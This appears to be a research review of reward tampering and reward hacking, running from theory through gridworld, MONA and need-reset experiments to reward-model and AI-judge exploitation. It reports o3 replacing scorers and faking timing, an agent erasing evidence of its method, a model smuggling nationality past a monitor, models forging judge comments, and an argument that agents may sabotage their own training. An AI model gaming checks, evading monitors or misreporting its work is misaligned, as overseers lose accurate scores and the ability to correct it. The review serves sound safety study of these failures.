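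If the designers reward the sensor reading, covering the sensor guarantees a reward of 1, minus a penalty of 0.05. If they instead reward the agent's later belief that the room is warm, the agent has little reason to cover the sensor. It would remember doing so, ignore the reading, and still give the room only a 0.1 chance of being warm. But rewriting that estimate would now guarantee a reward of 1, for a net reward of 0.9, which is well above what the agent would get from heating the room.

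In the last column, the agent scores each plan by how warm its present model predicts the room will be. The model correctly predicts that editing an estimate will not heat the room. Heating scores highest, and even doing nothing scores higher than either kind of tampering. Basing reward on the agent's belief therefore removes the incentive to manipulate the sensor, but it creates an incentive to alter the belief unless the agent judges its plans by its present model.

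The cure for sensor manipulation works only if the agent remembers covering the sensor. If it could make itself forget, its later belief would follow the false reading, and covering would again score close to 0.95. Designers could also try to make rewriting difficult. Heating would score highest in the middle column if the penalty for rewriting exceeded 0.4, but a more capable agent might find an easier way to rewrite. Everitt and colleagues expect that isolating or encrypting the reward process would eventually fail for the same reason.

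Using the present model doesn't protect the agent from errors in that model. If the model wrongly gave a 0.8 chance that warming the sensor with a hair dryer would heat the whole room, and the action carried a penalty of 0.1, the plan would score 0.7 and the agent would choose it. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

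The last column also describes only how the agent chooses. Suppose the agent rewrites its estimate by accident, and a training algorithm then computes reward from the rewritten estimate. The algorithm will make rewriting more likely, whatever the agent's model predicted. Designers therefore have to protect the reward used for learning as well as the scores used for planning.

### The case that advanced agents would intervene

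In the warm room example, the designers could tell the agent what to care about. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that has to learn its goal from its rewards.

In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the problem with a thought experiment about a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a computer reads the number and gives it to an agent as its reward. The agent then learns which actions raise the number.

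All the agent's experience could mean that it should maximise either the number on the box or the number that the camera passes on. As long as the two numbers agree, the agent can't tell from past rewards which explanation is right. It could find out by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward would be 1 whatever the box displayed, and an agent that plans for reward would then have a reason to keep the card there.

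Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the idea that what satisfied us was the sending of the reward itself, even if it seems obvious to us that the card is not what we meant. An agent that acts on this idea has reason to control how its reward arrives and to stop anyone who tries to take the card away. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave them none for growing food.

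Hibbard's design would avoid the ambiguity if designers could specify the goal separately, by pointing to the right part of the agent's model. Cohen doubts this is easy. He says that someone could type "make the world better" into the computer, but that there is no clear way to turn that text into a program that chooses actions accordingly.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several approaches that might keep an agent from altering its reward inputs, and their worries about each. An agent could care only about its very next reward, imitate people, avoid risk, or infer goals from human behaviour. It could also pick at random from a range of fairly good actions instead of always taking the best one, a method called quantilization.

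### Do trained agents seek reward?

The argument so far concerns agents that choose actions because they expect reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that training with reward does not normally produce such agents. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A robot of this kind would choose a cold room with a sensor reading "warm" over a warm room with a sensor reading "cold".

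Turner's objection is based on what reward does during training. In policy-gradient methods, a network tries some actions, and the algorithm adjusts it so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. If a robot turns on the heating and gets a reward, it becomes more likely to turn on the heating. The network doesn't need any concept of reward for this to work. And if the robot never covers the sensor during training, no reward strengthens that behaviour. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient training without a world model.

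Agents that plan with a learned world model need a separate argument. Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, describes such an agent, which can't query the reward function about imagined situations. It has to learn from experience which things lead to reward. It attaches the learned values to concepts in its world model, such as candy, friendship or a warm room, and uses them to plan. Reward can be one of those concepts, but the agent weighs it against the others.

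Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is wanting more reward, other things being equal, from a strong one, which is caring only about reward. If wanting reward is roughly the same as wanting to feel good, almost everyone has the weak drive but almost nobody has the strong one. People don't become addicted to cocaine by reading that it produces intense pleasure.

He says several factors affect whether such a drive appears. If learning gives credit to whatever came slightly before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself comes too late to get much credit. Learning also favours whichever concept predicts the reward first. For example, a child learns that candy brings a certain pleasure and, years later, that certain brain signals accompany the same pleasure. By then candy already predicts the pleasure, so almost no prediction error is left to make the brain signals desirable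 in themselves. Finally, learning may have a built-in bias towards some kinds of concept, such as simple sensory ones.

An agent could still develop a drive to wirehead. Byrnes thinks it unwise to control a robot with a literal reward button, because the robot might want to grab it. An agent that doesn't care about reward could also interfere with its training. If it wants to keep rooms warm and knows that further training might change that goal, it has a reason to sabotage the training, much as the rock-collecting agent avoids its user.

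### What each side has to assume

Cohen and colleagues' argument applies only to an agent that plans over the long term and learns its goal from reward. The agent must think of the hypothesis that the signal itself is what counts, and must not be so biased towards the intended goal that it ignores this possibility. It must also stand to gain more from testing the hypothesis than it gives up by doing so. To reach the worst outcome, the agent also needs a wide enough range of actions and the ability to outmanoeuvre the people who try to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that an AI limited to a few simple actions would not have a wide enough range, though access to the internet could change that.

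Turner has to assume that training seldom rewards tampering. If a network covers its sensor by chance and gets a high reward, the algorithm will strengthen that behaviour as readily as it strengthens turning on the heating. If this happens often enough, in enough different settings, the network might develop a general tendency to pursue the signal. He also has to assume that what the network learned to do in training carries over to situations where tampering is newly possible.

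Byrnes's argument requires the agent's learned values to settle on things in the world before they settle on reward, and to stay there. That is less likely if the agent keeps getting surprising rewards while it is thinking about the reward signal. The argument also doesn't cover a program that explicitly searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, as Ring and Orseau's agents do. The scores in the warm-room table show directly what such a program will do, but for a trained network they show only which behaviour would receive the most reward if training found it.

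## What happens when an agent can act on its sensors, tests or internal needs?

Agents often learn to tamper during training, at least in tasks where researchers have made tampering possible. Simple learning algorithms have learned to blind themselves and to block a camera, without the elaborate planning in Ring and Orseau's analysis. Language models have altered the programs that score their work. In one recent case, though, agents gave up a task that would have given them more reward than tampering did.

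### A bucket and a camera

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. On one board, the agent has to water tomato plants by walking over them. Each tomato has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step, and the agent gets reward for each one that looks watered. If the agent steps on the square that holds a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head, and every tomato then looks watered to it.

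The designers also kept a score, hidden from the agent, that counted the tomatoes that really were watered. They trained two standard reinforcement-learning programs for a million steps each. Both earned high reward but did badly on the hidden score, because they used the bucket instead of watering. A tomato that starts wet and gets no water has less than a 5 per cent chance of still being wet at the end of a 100-step episode.

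Leike and colleagues concede that the test can seem unfair, because the agent can't tell from its reward whether the bucket is a trick or an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters everything at once. The bucket was also within easy reach throughout training, so an agent could step on it by accident and then learn to stay. Turner's argument allows for agents learning to tamper under these conditions.

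In the camera task in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), tampering takes several moves. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can then push both boxes into the hole.

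Suppose the intended solution takes 10 steps, for a total reward of 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, and the trick takes 30, for a total reward of 2 − 0.30 = 1.70. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the time penalty cannot cancel the gain from the second box.

The bucket falsifies the observation that the program uses to compute reward. The camera only determines when the agent has to stop, so blocking it removes a limit on the reward but doesn't fake any boxes. In both tasks, a device that should track the state of the board no longer does.

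### Approving one step at a time

Pushing a box in front of the camera earns nothing at that moment. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens the move anyway, because it passes credit for later rewards back to the actions that made them possible. Farquhar and colleagues cut this link. Their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), trains each action on

r<sub>MONA</sub> = r<sub>I</sub> + r<sub>A</sub>

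where r<sub>I</sub> is the immediate reward and r<sub>A</sub> is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off in the future, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would.

With the totals above and some invented approval scores, the first move might look like this:

| First move | Immediate reward | Later reward | Approval | Ordinary score | MONA score |
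|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a box towards the hole | −0.01 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Push a box towards the camera | −0.01 | 1.71 | 0 | 1.70 | −0.01 |

The overseer doesn't need to recognise the second move as cheating. It is enough that the overseer sees no use for it.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the runs that Farquhar and colleagues released. Agents with ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 per cent of episodes and did what the designers intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the rates were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent. However, the approval scores in this task came from a program that already followed the intended solution, which made it an ideal overseer. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the agent had to take more of its later rewards into account to do well, but taking too many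 into account led it to block the camera again.

They also tried the method on a language model, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, so a model that could convey it in the rewritten text without being caught would score better.

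Ordinary training taught the model to smuggle the applicant's nationality past the monitor through its tone. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, more favourably than those of an otherwise identical English applicant, whom it should reject. The monitor did not detect this. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decision. But the smuggling returned when the researchers based approval on results, by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision. Approval has to depend on whether an action looks sensible beforehand, because approval based on results also rewards tricks that work.

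This restriction also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The Go program AlphaGo once made a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, whose tricks people could still mostly detect and patch.

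MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, and the agent still gains by making its next action look better to the overseer than it is. Designers can make the steps smaller, but each step must still be large enough to judge meaningfully.

Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the camera task with a simple learned one. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did what the designers intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and notes that an agent that fails at everything has little opportunity to cheat. It is therefore still unclear whether the benefit would remain with a realistic overseer.

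### Altering the tests

In the third MONA task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and got reward for each test that the code passed. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training produced correct tests that were very easy to pass. The resulting code earned high reward but did poorly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Models trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

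Writing easy tests exploits a weakness in the judging, and the model did it with permission to write tests. Some language-model agents have interfered with scoring that they had no permission to touch. METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, collected examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking is a loose term that covers both tampering and gaming. Most of the examples come from o3, a model that OpenAI released that year:

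- One task asked for a fast program. The code that o3 wrote searched the running scorer for the correct answer, which the scorer had already worked out, and returned it. It also switched off the synchronisation that the timer relied on, so the program seemed to take almost no time.
- In another attempt, o3 returned an object with its own definition of "equals", so that any comparison with the correct answer succeeded.
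- On a set of programming puzzles, o3 replaced the scoring program with one that reported success for every submission.

Disabling the timer is sensor manipulation, because the scoring rule stayed the same but received a false reading. Replacing the scorer changes the rule. The redefined "equals" falls in between, because the text of the scoring program stayed the same but the object it received changed what one of its instructions did.

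METR notes that o3 got no reward for its scores in these evaluations. The test score is a proxy for the reward that the model may have received for similar tricks in training. The examples are therefore evidence of habits that training probably created, not of an agent raising its own reward at that moment.

Misunderstanding what the user wanted doesn't explain most of the cases. After o3 produced the plan to copy the scorer's answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. When the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR thought the model could probably tell that the scenario was artificial. People who took METR's tests earned money for high scores,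 yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes similar behaviour in a 2026 METR study. An Anthropic agent used a loophole even though its instructions forbade cheating and workarounds. An internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then inserted code to erase the evidence people would use to check how it had reached its answer.

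### How often does it happen?

A single rate of "reward hacking" can hide whether agents tampered with tests or exploited weak ones. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists these as separate behaviours of coding agents. Test-oracle tampering means changing whatever decides if the code is correct, such as a test, an expected output or a setting that skips tests. Visible-test overfitting means writing code that works only for the tests the agent can see. For example, if a program should sort any list but is tested on only three, an agent that deletes a failing test is tampering, while one that writes code to recognise those three lists is overfitting, because it leaves the tests intact and exploits their small number.

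Even edits to the testing code need interpretation, because skipping a test can be legitimate, for example when the test cannot run on a particular system.

Overfitting is easier to measure. *SpecBench* (2026) gives each task a set of visible tests and a set of hidden ones, and calculates the gap

Δ = s<sub>visible</sub> − s<sub>hidden</sub>

where each s is the share of tests passed. For a database program, the visible tests check commands one at a time, and the hidden tests check whether they work together. A program that passes 95 per cent of the visible tests and 60 per cent of the hidden ones has a gap of 0.35.

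*SpecBench* treats any positive gap as reward hacking, but an honest programmer can also write code that passes simple tests and fails harder ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore uses a monitor to judge each solution instead of counting a failed hidden test as proof of cheating. It divides the confirmed cheats by the number of solutions that passed the visible tests. If 40 of 100 solutions pass and 10 of those cheated, the rate is 25 per cent. Dividing by all 100 would give 10 per cent, which could make a model look honest just because it usually failed the tests.

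METR found that an early version of o3 tried to cheat in 0.7 per cent of runs across HCAST, METR's broad collection of software tasks. On one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, o3 eventually cheated in every run. Overall, cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made the program easier to bypass and may have prompted the attempts. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder.

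These numbers are probably too low. METR found cheating either by inspecting suspiciously high scores or by having another model read the transcripts. When it used both methods on the same runs of an older Claude model, both caught the same two cases, transcript reading alone caught two more, and score inspection alone caught one.

Newer hacking rates come from *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic gave the model tasks it could not complete honestly, with and without a prompt that discouraged hacking.

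| Impossible task | Model | Hacking rate | Rate with a prompt against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

An agent facing an impossible task must either hack or fail, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary work and can't be compared with METR's 0.7 per cent. But the two models can be compared with each other. On the interface tasks, Opus 4.6 had hacked more with the prompt than without it. The newer model hacked less and responded better to the prompt, but it hacked on one in five attempts at the coding problems despite the prompt.

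*EvilGenie* (2025) also found that hacking became less common as Anthropic's reasoning models improved, though all three commercial coding agents it tested hacked at least sometimes. It could not rule out that the improved models solved the easier problems honestly but would still hack harder ones. All these percentages combine different kinds of cheating, so none of them measures how often an agent changed a test or scorer rather than exploiting a gap in it.

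METR warns that penalising detected cheating in training could teach a model to cheat in ways that the detector misses, much as the loan model learned to avoid its monitor. METR would prefer developers to use a detected cheat to find and repair the fault in the scoring program.

### Resetting a need

In Metoyer (2026), *Satisfied, Not Solving*, the agent could act on its own simulated needs rather than on something external, such as a camera or a test. The main task was DoorKey, in which an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. An agent that reaches the goal at step t scores 1 − 0.9 × t/640, so a quick solution scores nearly 1. An agent that doesn't reach the goal in time scores 0.

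Such a rare reward makes learning slow, so Metoyer added three needs that the agent would relieve on its way to the goal: to see new things, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step, up to a maximum of 1. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking up an object or opening a door lowers the matching need to zero. The drive is the sum of the squares:

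D = h<sub>explore</sub>² + h<sub>grasp</sub>² + h<sub>open</sub>²

The agent's reward at each step is the fall in D, in line with Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic rule. D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

The agent also had an action called "done", which normally did nothing. In half of the comparison, Metoyer made this action set all three needs to zero. An agent that took it got the full reward for relief without exploring, picking up or opening anything. The reward rule did not change, but its input no longer reflected what the agent had done.

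Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. The agents' needs grew either slowly (1/160 per step) or quickly (1/40), and training ran with or without normalisation, which rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience. Metoyer ran each combination 20 times from different random starting points. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes near the end of training.

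| Task | Growth | Normalisation | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | Slow | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | Slow | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | Fast | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | Fast | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | Slow | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In total, the agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. The success rate fell similarly in KeyCorridor, where the agent has to fetch a ball from behind a locked door.

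The needs helped as long as the agent could not reset them. With slow growth and normalisation on, agents with needs solved DoorKey in all 20 runs, while agents rewarded only for reaching the goal solved it in 11. Agents that could reset their needs solved it in only 1 run, so they did worse than agents with no needs. This comparison holds only with normalisation, because without it the agents with no needs never solved DoorKey either.

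### Why relief has a limit

A designer might have expected the reset to be harmless, because nobody can collect unlimited relief from it. Write D<sub>0</sub> for the drive at the start, D<sub>1</sub> for the drive after one step, and so on to the last step, T. The total relief is

(D<sub>0</sub> − D<sub>1</sub>) + (D<sub>1</sub> − D<sub>2</sub>) + … + (D<sub>T−1</sub> − D<sub>T</sub>) = D<sub>0</sub> − D<sub>T</sub>

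In this telescoping sum, each drive in the middle appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they all cancel. The drive can't be negative, so the total can't exceed D<sub>0</sub>, which is 0.75.

A second press therefore only recovers the reward the agent has lost since the first. After a press, all three needs are zero. If each need grows by 1/160 per step and nothing relieves it, each reaches 0.1 after 16 steps, and the drive is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. The agent's rewards over those steps add up to −0.03, and the next press gives a reward of +0.03.

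The limit also holds if later rewards count for less. Suppose each step's reward has γ times the weight of the one before, with γ no greater than 1. A drive in the middle, D<sub>t</sub>, now appears as −γ<sup>t−1</sup>D<sub>t</sub> and then as +γ<sup>t</sup>D<sub>t</sub>, which leaves −(1 − γ)γ<sup>t−1</sup>D<sub>t</sub>. The total becomes

D<sub>0</sub> − (1 − γ)(D<sub>1</sub> + γD<sub>2</sub> + … + γ<sup>T−2</sup>D<sub>T−1</sub>) − γ<sup>T−1</sup>D<sub>T</sub>

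Every term after D<sub>0</sub> is zero or negative, so the total is still at most 0.75. The proof doesn't depend on how the drive falls, so it applies to presses as well as to actual relief of the need.

### The learner failed, not the reward

An episode in which the agent never reaches the goal is thus worth at most 0.75. Reaching the goal is worth more. The shortest solution to a typical DoorKey layout takes 17 steps, which gives a task reward of 1 − 0.9 × 17/640, or 0.976. Discounted to the start of the episode with the γ used in training, 0.99, this is about 0.83. An agent that pressed the reset once and then solved the task would get about 0.83 + 0.75 = 1.58, minus a little for needs that grew along the way.

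Metoyer checked this by replaying solutions on 200 layouts of each task. At the growth rates used with the reset, the best of these solutions pressed the reset once or twice and returned at least 1.462 on every layout. The DoorKey agents trained with the reset got 0.69 to 0.72 on the same layouts. They collected 93 to 96 per cent of the possible relief but missed the larger reward.

In the warm-room example, the reward depended on the sensor's reading, so the best plan was to cover the sensor. Here the best plan is to tamper a little and still do the job. From the incentives alone, we would have expected the agent to reset its needs and then fetch the key.

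The trained agents kept choosing almost at random and did not settle into constant pressing. They picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent, and most episodes ran almost to the time limit. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press the reset in 14 per cent of steps. The trained agents pressed it in 6 to 10 per cent of steps when growth was slow and 19 to 27 per cent when it was fast. Metoyer therefore thinks it safer to say that PPO failed to learn the task than that it learned to tamper.

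Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random presses the reset about 91 times in 640 steps, which would keep its needs low and earn it nearly all the available relief, leaving little more relief to gain. The reward for the goal, which the agent reaches only occasionally by chance, then competes with frequent small rewards from pressing. The training logs fit this explanation. The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with the reset. Of the 77 runs that went on to fail, only 7 had partly learned to reach it before losing the skill.

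A similar problem may affect language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted the boards from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, including the tomatoes and the bucket, for language model agents. According to Metoyer, reinforcement learning locked the agents into strategies that earned reward early, before they had discovered safer ones.

Some agents in Metoyer's experiments also exploited the needs without using the reset. They repeatedly picked up and dropped the key, since each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. This behaviour accounts for the nine DoorKey runs that failed with fast growth and normalisation. It was gaming rather than tampering, because the agent really was holding the key each time. It was also a bad strategy, because the other two needs meanwhile rose almost to their maximum. The behaviour was more common when the needs grew faster. In KeyCorridor it appeared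 early in training and then went away.

### Charging for each press

Metoyer then made the agent pay for using the reset, in the DoorKey setting with slow growth and normalisation.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

With a penalty of 0.1 per press, the agents again solved the task in every run, though they learned more slowly than those without a reset, and 7 of the 20 still pressed at least once per episode. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of the 20 would solve the task at this penalty. An agent that pressed at random 91 times per episode would lose 9.1, far more than the 0.75 it could gain in relief.

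On a simplified grid, Metoyer calculated that the best policy stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. At 0.01, the best policy presses once and then goes to the goal, but the PPO agents pressed about 27 times per episode and usually failed. A penalty under which an ideal agent still reaches the goal may therefore be too small for a trained one. Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exact point at which learning recovers is unknown. Penalizing presses also requires a designer to know which action counts as tampering and to detect each use of it, which was easy here because Metoyer had built the button.

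The experiments cover two small tasks and one learning algorithm, with almost the same settings throughout. One setting controls how strongly training encourages varied behaviour, and a different value might have helped agents whose choices stayed nearly random. Metoyer compared the returns after the experiments had finished, and assumed an agent that can see the whole board, whereas the trained agents saw only a seven-by-seven area. The software also failed to register opened doors during the first episode in each copy of the environment, and the effect on learning is unknown. Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the main rounds of training, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses were not supported. The predicted collapse with the reset did occur, and in KeyCorridor it was worse than Metoyer had expected.

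## What happens when reward is computed from a learned model?

Designers who compute reward with a learned model rarely know in advance which inputs will make it give the wrong reward, so they can't simply penalize each one as Metoyer did with the reset. Some of those inputs may be ordinary-looking sentences.

Researchers have tried several such designs on language models. They differ in how close the learned part lies to the agent in training:

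| Source of the reward | Fixed during training | Learned | What the agent can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate reward model or AI judge | The judge, once its own training is over | The judge's standard for a good answer | The text that the judge reads |
| The agent's own grades | A rule that pays out the grade | The agent, which also does the grading | Its answer and its grade |
| The agent's confidence or majority answer | A short formula | The probabilities behind the agent's answers | Those same probabilities |
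| The agent's written reasoning | A penalty for mentioning shortcuts | The reasoning | What it writes down |

### A separate reward model

Developers often train chatbots from human comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to give each answer a score, r, so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

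If response A scores one point more than response B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time. The developers then freeze the reward model and train the chatbot to get high scores from it. During this training, the chatbot can begin to exploit the reward model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can push up a reward model's score before the answers get worse. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its score as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against the smaller models. As optimisation went on, the large model's score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

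The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the true quality followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, true quality is 0.75 when d is 1, peaks at 1 when d is 2, and returns to zero when d is 4. The peak corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

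True quality can fall only if at least some of the reward model's errors follow a pattern that the agent can learn, such as a preference for long answers. Random errors alone can't explain the fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus random noise, and the two vary equally. Answers that score 2 points above the mean will then have a true quality that averages 1 point above the mean. Optimisation improves quality by half as much as the scores suggest, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two kinds of error by splitting a judge's score into true quality, biases and noise, and defines reward hacking as training that raises the bias part while true quality stays flat or falls.

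Better reward models postpone the problem. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and those trained on more comparisons led to higher true quality, though models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Penalizing movement away from the original language model did not raise peak true quality and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, and on how far the language model may move from its starting point, K (the KL divergence itself):

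gain ∝ √(min{log M, K})

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. If data is the limit, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, so a developer with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion. Letting the language model move further than the data supports adds no gain and risks over-optimisation. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in experiments with current reward models. In those experiments, as in Gao's work, a larger reward model supplied the "true" quality.

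Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that quality rises and then falls with these methods too, following the same curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. The errors come from learning a standard from limited data, so they occur even without a separate reward model.

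### An AI judge

Developers increasingly use a general-purpose language model as the judge. They give it instructions and an answer, and its verdict becomes the reward. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) showed that many judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, accepted certain meaningless responses, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:", even though they had the correct answer for comparison.

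A judge can have a flaw that no agent ever finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, could predict which trick an agent would exploit first by multiplying two rates, and called the result its exposure:

rewarded tricks per training step = answers per step × share of answers that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

Each step used 256 answers. A trick that appears in 2 per cent of answers and that the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A trick that appears in only 0.5 per cent of answers but that the judge accepts 90 per cent of the time earns about 1.2. The agent should exploit the first trick sooner, although the judge is more vulnerable to the second. In the main experiments, an agent exploited a trick in 12 runs. The first trick it exploited had the highest exposure, meaning the expected number of rewards per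 step, in all 12 runs, but was the one the judge accepted most readily in only 6.

All 12 runs used hard problems. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each accepted answer gets about 0.5. On a hard problem, a trick is often the only accepted answer in its group, so training strengthens it much more than if the judge had accepted several answers.

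Lyu and colleagues had to plant these tricks because their small language model almost never produced them on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers). Without planting, no run led to exploitation within 300 steps. This supports Turner's point that training can't strengthen a behaviour the agent never tries. The result is only partly reassuring, because a trick has more chances to appear in a longer run or in a model that has learned similar tricks elsewhere.

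Agents can also exploit judges with answers that look normal. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on school maths problems, using judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. One problem required working out three numbers of pictures (5, 8 and 28) and adding them. A model got all three numbers right but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a judge several times its size accepted the solution.

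Wang tested the models on problems they hadn't trained on. These are the results for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters (adjustable weights), after 150 steps:

| Judge | Correct answers, before → after | Answers the judge accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
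| Qwen, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

With the weakest judge, the model ended up with almost no correct answers but a perfect score from the judge. The strongest judge prevented this decline but produced no improvement. Rewarding correct answers directly produced no clear improvement in this model either, so the judge may not be the reason it failed to improve. A model three times as large improved by 5.4 percentage points when Wang rewarded correct answers directly, but showed no clear improvement with any judge.

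In Wang's experiments, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training also accepted fewer wrong answers after it. Lyu and colleagues found almost the opposite in one comparison of two related judges on hard problems. The more accurate judge was exploited in all three of its runs, and the less accurate one in only one. The results probably differ because the judges faced different tricks. A judge that is good at checking arithmetic will catch more fluent wrong solutions, but an ordinary accuracy test contains hardly any answers that are just a lone bracket, so it can't measure whether the judge accepts them.

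### Answers that address the judge

Stronger models have found cruder ways to raise their reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths, with the smaller Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. Reward rose throughout training, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

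The model had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or another reviewer into its solutions. About 90 per cent of solutions contained these comments by the time training was 30 per cent complete, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. The judge's own assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Forging a comment from the judge is closer to tampering with the reward input than padding an answer is, because part of the text the judge reads is then falsely attributed. The distinction is hard to draw here because the agent is supposed to write the text, and a forged verdict is also text.

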